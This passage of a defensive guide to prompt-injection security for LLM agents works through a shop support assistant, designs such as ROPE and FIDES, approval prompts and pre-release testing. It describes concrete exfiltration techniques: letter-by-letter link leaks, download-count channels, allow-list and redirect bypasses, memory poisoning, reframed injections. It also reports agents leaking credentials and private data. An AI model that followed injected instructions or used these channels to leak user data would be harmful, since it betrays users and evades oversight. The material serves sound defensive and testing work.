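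In the first version, the email enters the context of a model that can call every tool. If the model follows the instruction, it looks up the other customer's order and drafts a reply about the late parcel, with that customer's address near the bottom. An employee who has 80 drafts to check may take it for the sender's own address and press send. The only safeguards are the model's training, any filters and the employee's attention.

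In the new version, the intake code finds the attacker's own account, if there is one, and the reader then receives the email. Even if the injection takes full control of the reader, the attacker can only choose one of the ten request types and supply an order number, because the form has no field for an email address or an instruction. That could be the victim's order number, if the attacker has learned it, so the case code searches only the verified sender's orders. It finds no match and passes the ticket to an employee without a draft.

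If the attacker gives the number of an order they really placed, the shop drafts a reply about that order. The writer doesn't receive the attacker's email or anyone else's data. The case code also leaves out the delivery note and gift message, which the attacker could have written when placing the order. If a developer included them by mistake, an injection there might produce a strange reply, but the writer would have no other customer's address to reveal.

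Much of this protection comes from restricting whose orders the code can find, which would have helped the first version too. The separation also protects against injections that the restriction doesn't cover, such as one that makes the model search the help articles for staff-only pages or write a false statement about the refund policy.

This design lowers the quality of the shop's replies. If a customer writes that the parcel was for a birthday, the reply won't mention it, because the form has no field for it. An email that asks about three unrelated things may fit none of the ten types. A free-text summary on the form could carry these details, but it would also let an attacker's words reach the writer. A better compromise is to show the employee the original email beside the draft, so they can add the personal touch. The shop could also send unusual emails straight to staff and see how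 many there are before adding more types.

### Rules that follow data by its origin

The case code accepts an order number only if it appears in the sender's own records. Some systems also restrict where values can come from when an agent's steps aren't fixed in advance.

One approach labels everything the agent reads. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed, tracks whether each piece of data is trustworthy and who may see it. A result that draws on several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose assistant answers unread emails. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. After reading both emails, the assistant can share its reply only with people entitled to read both:

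{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the assistant can't send him the reply without asking Alex. The rule would work the same way if an attacker were involved. The drawback is that a single restricted email affects everything the assistant writes afterwards, even a reply that doesn't use it.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks individual values instead. The agent can read anything and choose its own steps, but before it takes an action that changes data or sends it out, ordinary code checks where the important values came from. The important value is the recipient for a payment and the list of addresses for an email.

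ROPE trusts three origins:

- the user's request, along with account details such as the user's own email address
- content from a sender the user named, if the platform has verified the sender's identity
- the user's own records, such as past orders, but only the fields that no outsider can write

Each sensitive value has a default rule for which of these origins are acceptable. Before the agent starts, a model called the router reads the user's request and adjusts the rules to fit it. If the user asks the agent to set up the meeting Carol described in her email, the router adds Carol's address as an acceptable source for the meeting's title. The router never reads web pages, emails or other outside content, so an injection can't influence it.

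While the agent works, the code records the origin of each text it reads. It allows a call f with values x only if

x_p ∈ A(p) for every sensitive value p of f

where A(p) is the set of values that appear in the origins accepted for p. A(p) grows as the agent reads more trusted text, so the agent can use an address it has only just found in Carol's email. The match has to be complete. If the customer's records contain order 48213, the code doesn't accept 4821.

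Ma and colleagues prove that the decision about a given value doesn't depend on how an attacker words the injection, so rewording it, the usual way around a filter, doesn't help. They also prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't pass a rule based on origin. The proofs assume that the platform's identity checks are sound, that outsiders can't write to the trusted records, and that the developers' list of sensitive values is complete. The proofs don't guarantee that the agent picks the right value, so an injection could still get it to email the wrong one of two people the user had named.

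Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini as percentages. DRIFT compares the agent's actions with a sequence of steps predicted from the request, and Progent turns the request into a list of permitted calls.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
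|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 35.7 | 49.6 |
| Repeating the request | 50.0 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| DRIFT | 18.3 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROPE | 36.7 | 29.4 | 0.3 |

CaMeL stopped every attack on all four models but completed no tasks. The models are old, and a newer planner might do better, but most AgentDyn tasks are poorly suited to a plan made in advance. With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the time on all four models, and the agents completed 59 to 84 per cent as many tasks as they did without a defence.

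ROPE's advantage was smaller on AgentDojo, where the user's request usually specifies more of the task. ROPE let through about 4 per cent of attacks there, and DRIFT and Progent did about as well. On AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B, an adaptive attack that kept rewording its injections raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent but had almost no effect on ROPE.

Three of ROPE's five designers also worked on AgentDyn, and four worked on the adaptive attack, so a test by outsiders would be useful. Two of the five had also worked on DRIFT, ROPE's strongest rival, so they are less likely to have treated it unfairly.

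Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 of the standard attacks got past ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the agent sent harmful text to a legitimate recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague called Alice, and text in the article caused the agent to send her a phishing link as well. This is the same weakness as in the schedule example, where the wrong content also went to the right recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from text that an attacker could write.

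That last situation also accounts for most of the lost usefulness. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, and the code could not tell a genuine number from one an attacker had inserted, so it refused the payment. ROPE had blocked something in 96 of the tasks that failed without an attack, and 83 of those failed for this kind of reason. A bank could solve the problem for bills by keeping a verified list of companies and their account numbers, which would count as a trusted record.

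ROPE also needs a capable router. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With Gemini 3 Flash instead, 5.8 per cent of attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded, because Gemini relaxed the default rules far more often. When the code let the router tighten the rules but never relax them, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers tested, but agents using the cheaper routers completed only 15 to 18 per cent of the tasks.

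The support assistant can use fixed rules written by the developers instead of a router. Every request arrives in an untrusted email, so there is no trusted user whose request could adjust the rules, and the shop's standing task is the same each time.

### Hostile users

Most of these designs assume that the user is honest. In plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute, the user's request determines the plan, so a hostile user can ask for a harmful one. ROPE also trusts the user's request. This is reasonable for an assistant that works in the user's own mailbox with the user's own permissions, because users gain nothing by tricking it into showing them their own email. A shop whose assistant serves customers can't assume that they are all honest.

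The action-selector and context-minimisation patterns help against hostile users. With an action-selector, a user can only trigger actions on a fixed list, and because the model writes no text of its own, the user can't get it to write an embarrassing answer and share it. Context minimisation keeps a user's arguments away from the model that writes the answer. Map-reduce helps when the hostile user supplies one of the documents, as a job applicant does, but not when they write the question.

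The redesigned support assistant resists the multi-turn discount attack for the same reasons. The customer can write four emails about a spoiled birthday, but the model that writes replies doesn't receive the conversation, so earlier concessions can't build up. The case code calculates the discount from the courier's records. The customer can still lie about which type of problem they have, or combine vouchers from separate threads if the shop keeps no running total.

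These patterns do little to stop a general chatbot from giving dangerous information to users who want it. The harm is in the answer itself, and a chatbot that answers open questions has to read the question and write freely.

### Use in products

Several companies have built parts of these designs into products, though mostly in experimental or partial form.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let a model do routine work on software projects, separate proposing a change from making it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can only read the project while it runs, and that it queues its proposed changes. After it finishes, ordinary code checks them against limits set by the workflow's author, such as no more than three proposed code changes per run, and can also remove web addresses and secrets from the text. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, separate jobs with their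 own permissions then make the changes that the limits allow.

This controls which actions the agent can cause, but the model that reads strangers' text still writes the content. In July 2026 the security company Noma showed the consequences with an attack it called GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider without an account on the victim's systems could obtain data from private projects by posting an issue, a kind of public bug report. The attack shows that limiting the type and number of changes can't protect private data if the agent can read it and one of the permitted changes is public. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, so the attack doesn't show that every such workflow was exposed.

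Labels address that combination. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which a bug report contains instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent can read the file, but the result carries a private label, and the code blocks the comment because comments are public. The toolkit also applies the dual LLM pattern by default.

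The feature is still experimental, and its default is risky because the code treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. The results of an unlabelled order lookup in the support assistant would count as safe to send to anyone. Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to GitHub's command-line assistant, but only as an experimental option that covers some of its tools.

Google's Chrome browser borrows less of the design. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, that approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. The second model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so a page can't inject instructions into it directly. But the main model still reads untrusted pages and chooses the actions, and the second model can misjudge them.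 An agent that must browse any site for any purpose is close to the general-purpose kind that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought could not offer guarantees, and Parker accordingly presents the check as one layer among several.

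## Limiting what the model can read and where it can send data

When an agent browses the web or works through a whole mailbox, its developers can't keep all untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions. They can still limit the harm an injection does by restricting what the model can read and where the surrounding software can send data. This applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task requires.

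Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case from February 2026 in which a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt read like ordinary set-up instructions, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic work in this situation.

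### Whose permissions to use

To apply a user's permissions before retrieval, the code sends the user's identity along with the query, and the search service leaves out any files the user can't open. The code then checks the current permissions of each remaining file, in case the search index is out of date.

Some features serve two people with different permissions. The employee who checks the support assistant's drafts can look up any order, while the customer who wrote the email may see only their own. If the search used the employee's permissions, a stranger could send an email that makes the assistant retrieve any order in the shop. The code should retrieve only what both the employee and the customer may read.

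Even the user's own permissions are usually far wider than a task needs. For its Chrome browsing agent, Google designed a component that decides which sites are relevant to the task without reading any web pages. Parker describes two lists, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome hides the content of all other sites from the agent, and the agent can send data it has read only to sites on the second list. The first version tracked only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adding more.

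*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, demonstrates the kind of theft this design is meant to prevent. The researchers used OpenAI's Atlas browser, in agent mode, to steal data from one site through another. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for this attack, provided an injection succeeded.

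Developers can apply the same idea to an office assistant that handles email. When the assistant summarises a message from outside the company, the code gives it no access to internal files. When it searches those files, the code leaves out external mail. But if an employee asks whether a supplier's quote matches the contract, the assistant needs both. The employee could select the email and the contract by hand, so that an injection in the email could reach only that contract.

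### Credentials and secrets

A model can use a tool without seeing its password. For example, the model requests an order lookup, and the code adds the database password when it runs the call. An injection might still trigger an unwanted lookup, but the attacker can't use it to steal the password for use elsewhere. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The agent's isolated environment gets a single-session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's account.

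When a programming agent has to handle credentials directly, Willison recommends using accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems. He also describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork involving a less obvious kind of credential. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a sign-in, so an attacker who obtained the link could download the file. A shop that sends invoices this way should make the links expire quickly and keep them out of the model's context.

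A restriction on one tool may not apply to the others. Google's programming software Antigravity blocked its file viewer from opening certain private files, but in a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor, the model read one by running a system command. The operating system could have blocked both routes, since every tool opens files through it.

### What may enter memory

Developers need to limit memory separately because a single injection can affect every later session. In ZombieAgent, a Radware attack on ChatGPT, the attacker planted rules in the assistant's memory. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that ChatGPT loaded these rules at the start of each new conversation, so the attacker never had to send another email. Newer models are harder to attack this way but not immune. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*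 shows how an image generated by ChatGPT got Claude Opus 4.7 to save false memories.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a similar problem in Claude Code, where Cisco's researchers turned a routine developer task into a lasting injection. Anthropic expects products will increasingly need classifiers that check stored material when a session starts. These would have the same weaknesses as other injection classifiers, so controlling what gets saved is better.

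Ordinary code can control what the model saves to memory. Once a session includes untrusted text, the code can block all new memories or hold each one until the user approves it. It can also accept only fixed fields, such as a preferred language, and give every entry a source and an expiry date. The assistant will then forget some things the user wanted it to remember, such as a preference they mentioned while reading an email. For the support assistant, the shop can build the memory from its own records of past complaints and compensation, without saving any text from the emails.

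### Allow-lists and the services behind them

With an allow-list for destinations, the code checks each outgoing request against a list of approved sites and refuses requests to any other site. Anthropic used to think of its list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an entry permits every function an agent can reach on that site.

Willison describes several lists of allowed domains that permitted more than their developers intended. The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store data included in a web address. Salesforce's list contained an expired domain, so researchers registered it and received the stolen data. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.

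Claude Code had two subtler flaws. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code*, a prompt injection could make it request an attacker's files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The site counts such requests as downloads, so the attacker could read a message from the download counts. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6186 · Anthropic · Claude-Code* (2026) describes a version that checked only whether an address began with an approved name. An attacker could register a longer domain that began the same way, so the code should compare the whole hostname.

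An allow-list that checks only the first address fails when an approved site forwards requests to another one. With a redirect, the approved site replies with a new address, which the browser or tool then requests. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites support redirects. A tool can protect against them by checking each new address before following it. With a relay, like the Teams service in EchoLeak, the approved site makes the second request itself. The developer's code cannot check that request, so the developer has to remove the relay from the list or block the function that fetches addresses.

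Sometimes neither is possible. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, and the January 2026 attack used that access to upload files to the attacker's account. Anthropic's fix checks the account as well as the destination. A proxy, a program that handles the agent's outgoing traffic, now passes a request only if it carries the token for the current session. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. It has to run in the agent's environment because a request from Cowork looks the same to the servers as one from any other customer.

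This isolation prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside Cowork's environment. Anthropic provides logs, but administrators can retrieve them only afterwards.

### Images and links on the screen

The safest way to display a model's answer is as text with no images. If the application needs pictures, its code can insert them from its own files, so that the model supplies only a product number, not a URL. A content security policy is a useful second check because it makes the browser block outside images even if a bug lets the markup through.

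Some developers load images through a proxy, which hides the user's IP address from the outside site. But the proxy still requests the full image URL, including any private data the model has put in it. A proxy prevents the leak only if it refuses URLs the model could have written. For images in an incoming email, the proxy can fetch and store copies before the model runs, when the URLs can't contain anything from the model's context.

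Links need similar treatment. If the page shows a link's full address, a user might notice personal details in it, unless the model has encoded them. Having code build the links is safer. In the support assistant's drafts, code could insert a link to the courier's tracking page from the order record and remove every other link. Customers would lose the occasional useful link to an outside site.

A product that posts to a messaging app should also turn off link previews. Willison (2024) notes that Slack lets an app do this for each message it posts.

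### Claude's web-fetch tool

A browsing tool can't use a short list of approved sites, but it can refuse addresses that the model has made up. Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* says Claude can fetch a web page only if its address has already appeared in the conversation, whether from a user's message, the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. If an injection tells Claude to add private data to an address and open it, the resulting address is new, so the code refuses it however persuasive the injection is.

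When the tool came out, Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so the tool accepts every address in that text.

Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found another gap, in the Claude chat app. Claude could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul's site had Claude spell out answers by following links that each stood for one letter. The site presented this as a way for AI assistants to sign in, and it showed the pages with these links only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

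Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem. It then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account. The change makes browsing less useful, because Claude can no longer go from a contents page to a chapter unless the user or a search supplies the chapter's address.

The code had worked as designed, but the rule was weak because it explicitly accepted addresses from fetched pages. In January, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* had already reported that ZombieAgent got around a similar rule, which let ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as provided. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker's email supplied one address for each letter and digit.

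Limiting the number of fetches reduces such leaks. If the model chooses among 26 links for each fetch, five fetches can reveal only five letters. That would protect most of a long document, but four fetches with ten links to choose from are enough to reveal a four-digit code. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this limit, but the guide lists no default, so the developer has to set it.

ChatGPT loads a web address automatically only if OpenAI's own crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user before loading the address. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

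This test has a similar gap. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that anyone with a large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. It suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. An attacker would then need a new page for each repeated character, which would slow the leak but not stop it.

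### The Framing Gap study

A developer could also instruct the model to keep a secret. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) compared such instructions with limits enforced by code. The test agent had a fake secret in its context, a web page to summarise and a tool for sending data to a web address. The system prompt told the agent not to reveal the secret to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted site. The tool recorded what the agent tried to send without actually sending it.

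Each trial used a clean page and a page with an injection. An attack succeeded only if the agent leaked the secret with the injected page but not with the clean one. The ten plain attacks included direct orders, hidden text and false urgency. The reframed attacks sought the same leak but presented the secret as a routine part of the task, such as a required field or an integrity check, or used a destination whose name resembled the trusted site's. Each attack ran 10 or 20 times against each model. The table gives the average success rates as percentages.

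| Model | Plain attacks | Reframed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 27.5 |

Individual attacks varied widely around the averages. On GPT-4o, two reframed attacks succeeded in all 20 trials and two others never did. Even among five paraphrases of the integrity-check attack, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of the five would succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time. But that attacker starts with an idea already known to work. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings from scratch, none succeeded in 130 trials.

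They then tested defences against the reframed attacks. The first four rows of the table come from GPT-4o, and the next four from a separate set-up with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| No confidentiality rule | 38.1 |
| Short confidentiality rule | 31.9 |
| Rule listing forbidden behaviours "in any form" | 0 |
| The same list without "in any form" | 48.8 |
| No defence | 21.2 |
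| Separate input channel for untrusted text | 38.8 |
| SecAlign, training against injection | 32.5 |
| Planner and reader split | 0 |
| Destination allow-list | 0 by construction |

The same GPT-4o set-up gave 40.0 per cent in one run and 31.9 per cent in another, so the short rule may have had no effect. For the same reason, the Llama results don't show that a separate channel or SecAlign made the agent less safe.

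The longer rule stopped all 120 attacks when it included the words "in any form". When those words were removed, 39 of 80 attacks succeeded, even though the rule still listed behaviours such as signing or appending the secret. Rahman and Kim call the rule brittle because it works only if the model recognises each injected request as something the rule covers, and a small change in wording can affect that. They couldn't test whether "in any form" would hold against new framings, because the ones they tried had failed even against the short rule.

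The allow-list's result of zero leaks follows from the study's definitions rather than from measurement. The study counts data sent to any site except the trusted one as a leak, and the allow-list refuses every such request, so no wording or encoding can change the result. This assumes that every outgoing request passes through the check, that the code reads addresses correctly, and that the trusted site neither forwards data nor lets outsiders collect it. The allow-lists in Superhuman, Salesforce and Claude Code failed on the last two assumptions. The guarantee also doesn't cover secrets that the agent includes in its reply to the user.

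The planner and reader split, a form of the dual LLM pattern, also protects the secret by design, because the planner holds the secret and chooses the tool call without seeing the page, while the reader summarises the page without having the secret. In nine of ten clean runs, the summary still named the page's main subjects. The task was easy for the split because the plan didn't depend on the page. The paper also mentions one planner slip in 100 trials, which doesn't match the zero it reports for plain attacks.

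A filter that searched outgoing data for the secret did much worse. When attacks told GPT-4o to encode the secret, the filter only cut their success rate from 56.7 to 50.0 per cent. A version that decoded the data first stopped every encoding its designers had expected but missed a simple letter-substitution code every time.

The success rates are a poor guide to current products because the models are old, the agent took only one step, and the task never required the secret. ChatGPT itself also resisted all 48 valid trials of similar attacks, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Whatever the success rates, keeping secrets out of the context prevents the model from leaking them.

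### Asking the user

If code can't determine whether a transfer is legitimate, the feature can ask the user to approve it. The approval prompt has to give the user enough information to decide. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts contain only a raw command on a single line.

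Even checking the exact action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and neither the file name nor the recipient looks wrong.

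They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions between them. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
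| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

In the invoice example, the last prompt quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from the full invoices, with links to the steps that produced it. The difference in results between the last two prompts could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these prompts.

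Users are likely to approve harmful requests at a higher rate in daily use, where such requests are rare and people stop expecting them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of prompts, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically.

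Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a user may only be tired of being asked.

Asking users for approval less often should help them pay attention. Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84 per cent by letting Claude Code work freely inside a restricted environment. Users can also set general limits, such as permitting email only to one company's addresses. But Salerno and colleagues cite a simulation with 113 people in which policies written by users blocked less overreach than approving or automatically reviewing each action. General limits seem most useful when developers or administrators write them carefully.

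An employee already confirms each of the support assistant's drafts by sending it. The helpdesk page can show the recipient, the order that supplied each personal detail, and every link in full. In the study, the fullest prompts took 17 seconds longer than the shortest. If showing this information added the same time to each draft, checking 80 drafts would take about 23 minutes more. If a detail belongs to another customer, the code should block the draft without asking the employee. It should also require a new approval if the draft changes after the employee has checked it.

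### When a channel has to stay open

A general browsing feature can't be limited to a short list of destinations, so removing the private data is usually better. The browsing model can run in a session without access to memory, mail or files. If the user wants a hotel near a meeting in their calendar, the code can pass the model just the city and the date. An injection on a hotel site could then leak only those two facts from the calendar. The results will be less personal, and the user may have to repeat information the assistant already has. Anthropic's guide similarly advises against using web fetch with sensitive data outside trusted environments.

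An email feature has to be able to send messages, so developers can't close its main outbound channel. Code can restrict replies to people already in the thread and require confirmation for any new address, but this doesn't help if the attacker is the person receiving the reply. For a support assistant, developers can also limit replies to a fixed list of allowed details, because a reply about an order needs only a few details from that order. They can't write such a list for an executive's mail assistant, because one reply may need a contract price and the next a travel plan.

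The developers can have the user choose which files that assistant may use for each reply and approve the finished message before it is sent. These steps take up some of the time the assistant was meant to save, and a tired user may still approve a bad message. If the mailbox holds legal advice or medical records, it may be better not to let the assistant answer outsiders at all.

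## Testing a feature before release

The redesigned support assistant is meant to keep text written by strangers away from the code that chooses actions. Before release, the shop has to check that the finished product, including the helpdesk page, the database accounts and everything else around the model, does this. The shop starts with a threat model, a written account of what an attacker could want from the feature and how they could get it.

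### Building the threat model

1. List all the data that any part of the feature can read.
2. List everyone who can write text that ends up in a model's context.
3. List every action the feature can cause, including actions that staff take because of its output.
4. List every outbound channel.
5. Mark each combination that would let someone get data, or cause an action, that they aren't entitled to.

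For the support assistant, the data includes orders, addresses, old tickets, help articles and the system prompt. The developers should compile this list from each account's actual permissions, because the design documents may be wrong. If the account used for order lookup can also read payment records, those go on the list even though nobody meant the assistant to use them.

The people who can write to the context are email senders, customers who fill in delivery notes, the courier and the shop's staff. The actions are looking up an order, searching the help articles, calculating compensation and saving a draft, which an employee then sends. The outbound channels are the sent reply and any image or link on the helpdesk page. An error-tracking service is also an outbound channel if it stores the text of failed requests on another company's servers.

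For step 5, David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Developers mark any access beyond that level. David C also advises them to judge each tool by the worst that could happen if an attacker used it directly.

The table shows some of the marked combinations.

| Who writes the text | What they could get or cause | Route | What should prevent it |
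|---|---|---|---|
| Email sender | Another customer's address | The reply | The code searches only the verified sender's orders |
| Email sender | Staff-only help articles | The reply | The search covers only public articles |
| Courier, or someone who alters its records | The address on the order | An image in the draft | The helpdesk page loads no outside images |
| Customer, over several emails | A discount above 10 per cent | A confirmed offer | The code calculates the discount |
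| Customer, in several threads | Several vouchers for one order | The checkout | A running total for each order |
| Email sender | A change to someone else's later reply | The assistant's memory | The memory holds only the shop's own records |

Each row needs at least one test. If the last column is empty, the developers have found a design problem and should fix it before they test anything.

### Replacing the model with the attacker

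Some of these tests don't need a model. Testers can replace the reader, the part that turns an email into a short form, with a small program that fills in the form as badly as an attacker could. For example, they could run all 60 combinations of the ten request types and six kinds of order number: the sender's own, another customer's, a cancelled one, one that doesn't exist, a malformed one and an empty box.

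Testers can also replace the model that writes replies with a program that returns a draft containing an externally hosted image, a link to a test server and a 40 per cent discount. They then check which of these get past the saving code and the helpdesk page.

A pass in these tests is stronger evidence than a pass against a live model, because the result doesn't depend on whether the testers found the right words. The code can still have a bug that none of the 60 cases triggers, but an attacker can't get around the code just by rewording an email.

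### Planted secrets

To test for leaks, the testers fill a copy of the shop's database with fictional customers, each with an address on an invented street that appears nowhere else. If one of those streets appears in a reply to someone else, or in a request to the testers' server, the assistant has leaked data, and the street name shows which record it came from. The old tickets, the staff-only articles and the system prompt each contain a different planted secret. The secrets should look like ordinary data, since a model may handle something labelled as a secret more carefully than a street name.

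Testers have to watch every place the data could arrive, since the reply itself may look harmless, as it usually did in the experiment by Lan and colleagues. The test therefore needs a real browser showing the helpdesk page, a record of all outgoing traffic and a server that stands in for the attacker's website. That server should keep accepting requests for at least an hour after each conversation, because the saved files in ReLeak sent out data several minutes late.

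Searching for the exact street name won't catch a secret that the model has encoded. Testers can instead count every request to an unapproved address as a failure, whatever it contains. They can also run the same attack many times with two different secrets. If someone who sees only the outside traffic can tell which secret was in use more often than chance, some information has escaped. Dongol's proofs use the same idea to define a leak.

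Each attack also needs a control run, in which the same email arrives without the injected instruction. If the address leaks anyway, the likely cause is an ordinary permissions bug.

### Conversations and stored instructions

To test the discount rule, the testers give an attacking program its goal and let it write each email after reading the last reply. They might allow three threads, with eight emails per thread and two rewrites of each refused email. Ordinary code can check most of the results by looking for a percentage above 10 and adding up the vouchers for each order. People should still read a sample, because a draft could promise "nearly half off" without using a number.

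The redesigned assistant should do well because the model that writes replies never receives the conversation. The test is still worth running because a developer may have put the email thread back to make the replies friendlier. When an attack succeeds, testers can look for the shortest run of final messages that still works, as Wei and colleagues did, and keep it as a quick check for later versions.

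Testing for stored instructions requires separate sessions. In the first, an email asks the assistant to end all future replies with an odd but harmless phrase. The testers then start new sessions from other accounts, some on a related subject and some not. They check separately whether the system stored the instruction, whether it later retrieved the instruction, and whether the phrase appeared in a reply. Storage alone should count as a failure, because a new model or a better search could activate an instruction that has no effect today. Finally, the testers delete the original email and everything derived from it, then run the later sessions again.

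### Ordinary work

An assistant that refused every email would leak nothing, but it would also be useless. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A shop should score the two separately, so that a high score for helpfulness can't make up for a leaked address.

The shop could take 400 past emails, replace the personal details, and count how many of the resulting drafts an employee could send with little editing. The set should include angry complaints, long forwarded threads and emails that raise several problems at once, because filters tend to make mistakes on those. Running the test with and without each defence shows how that defence affects the number of usable drafts. If 88 per cent of the drafts are usable, the margin of error is about three points either way, so a small difference between two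 versions may be due to chance.

### Reading the results

Suppose the testers run 300 independent attacks and see no leaks. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 300 trials produce no leaks, the upper limit on the true leak rate is about 1 per cent. If the rate were any higher, at least 95 per cent of 300-trial tests would produce at least one leak.

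One per cent sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. The chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A feature with that weakness can still pass 300 tests in a row, so a clean run doesn't rule out an attacker who would probably succeed within 100 emails.

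The shop might instead want 95 per cent confidence that the chance of at least one of 100 attempts succeeding is at most 5 per cent. The success rate per attempt would then have to be below about 0.05 per cent, and the testers would need some 5,840 trials without a leak. A program can run and check that many, but it would take a long time if people had to read the results. It's much easier to limit the number of attempts or put the rule in code.

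These calculations assume independent trials. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.4 per cent. But if the ten runs of each scenario nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the limit is 4.1 per cent.

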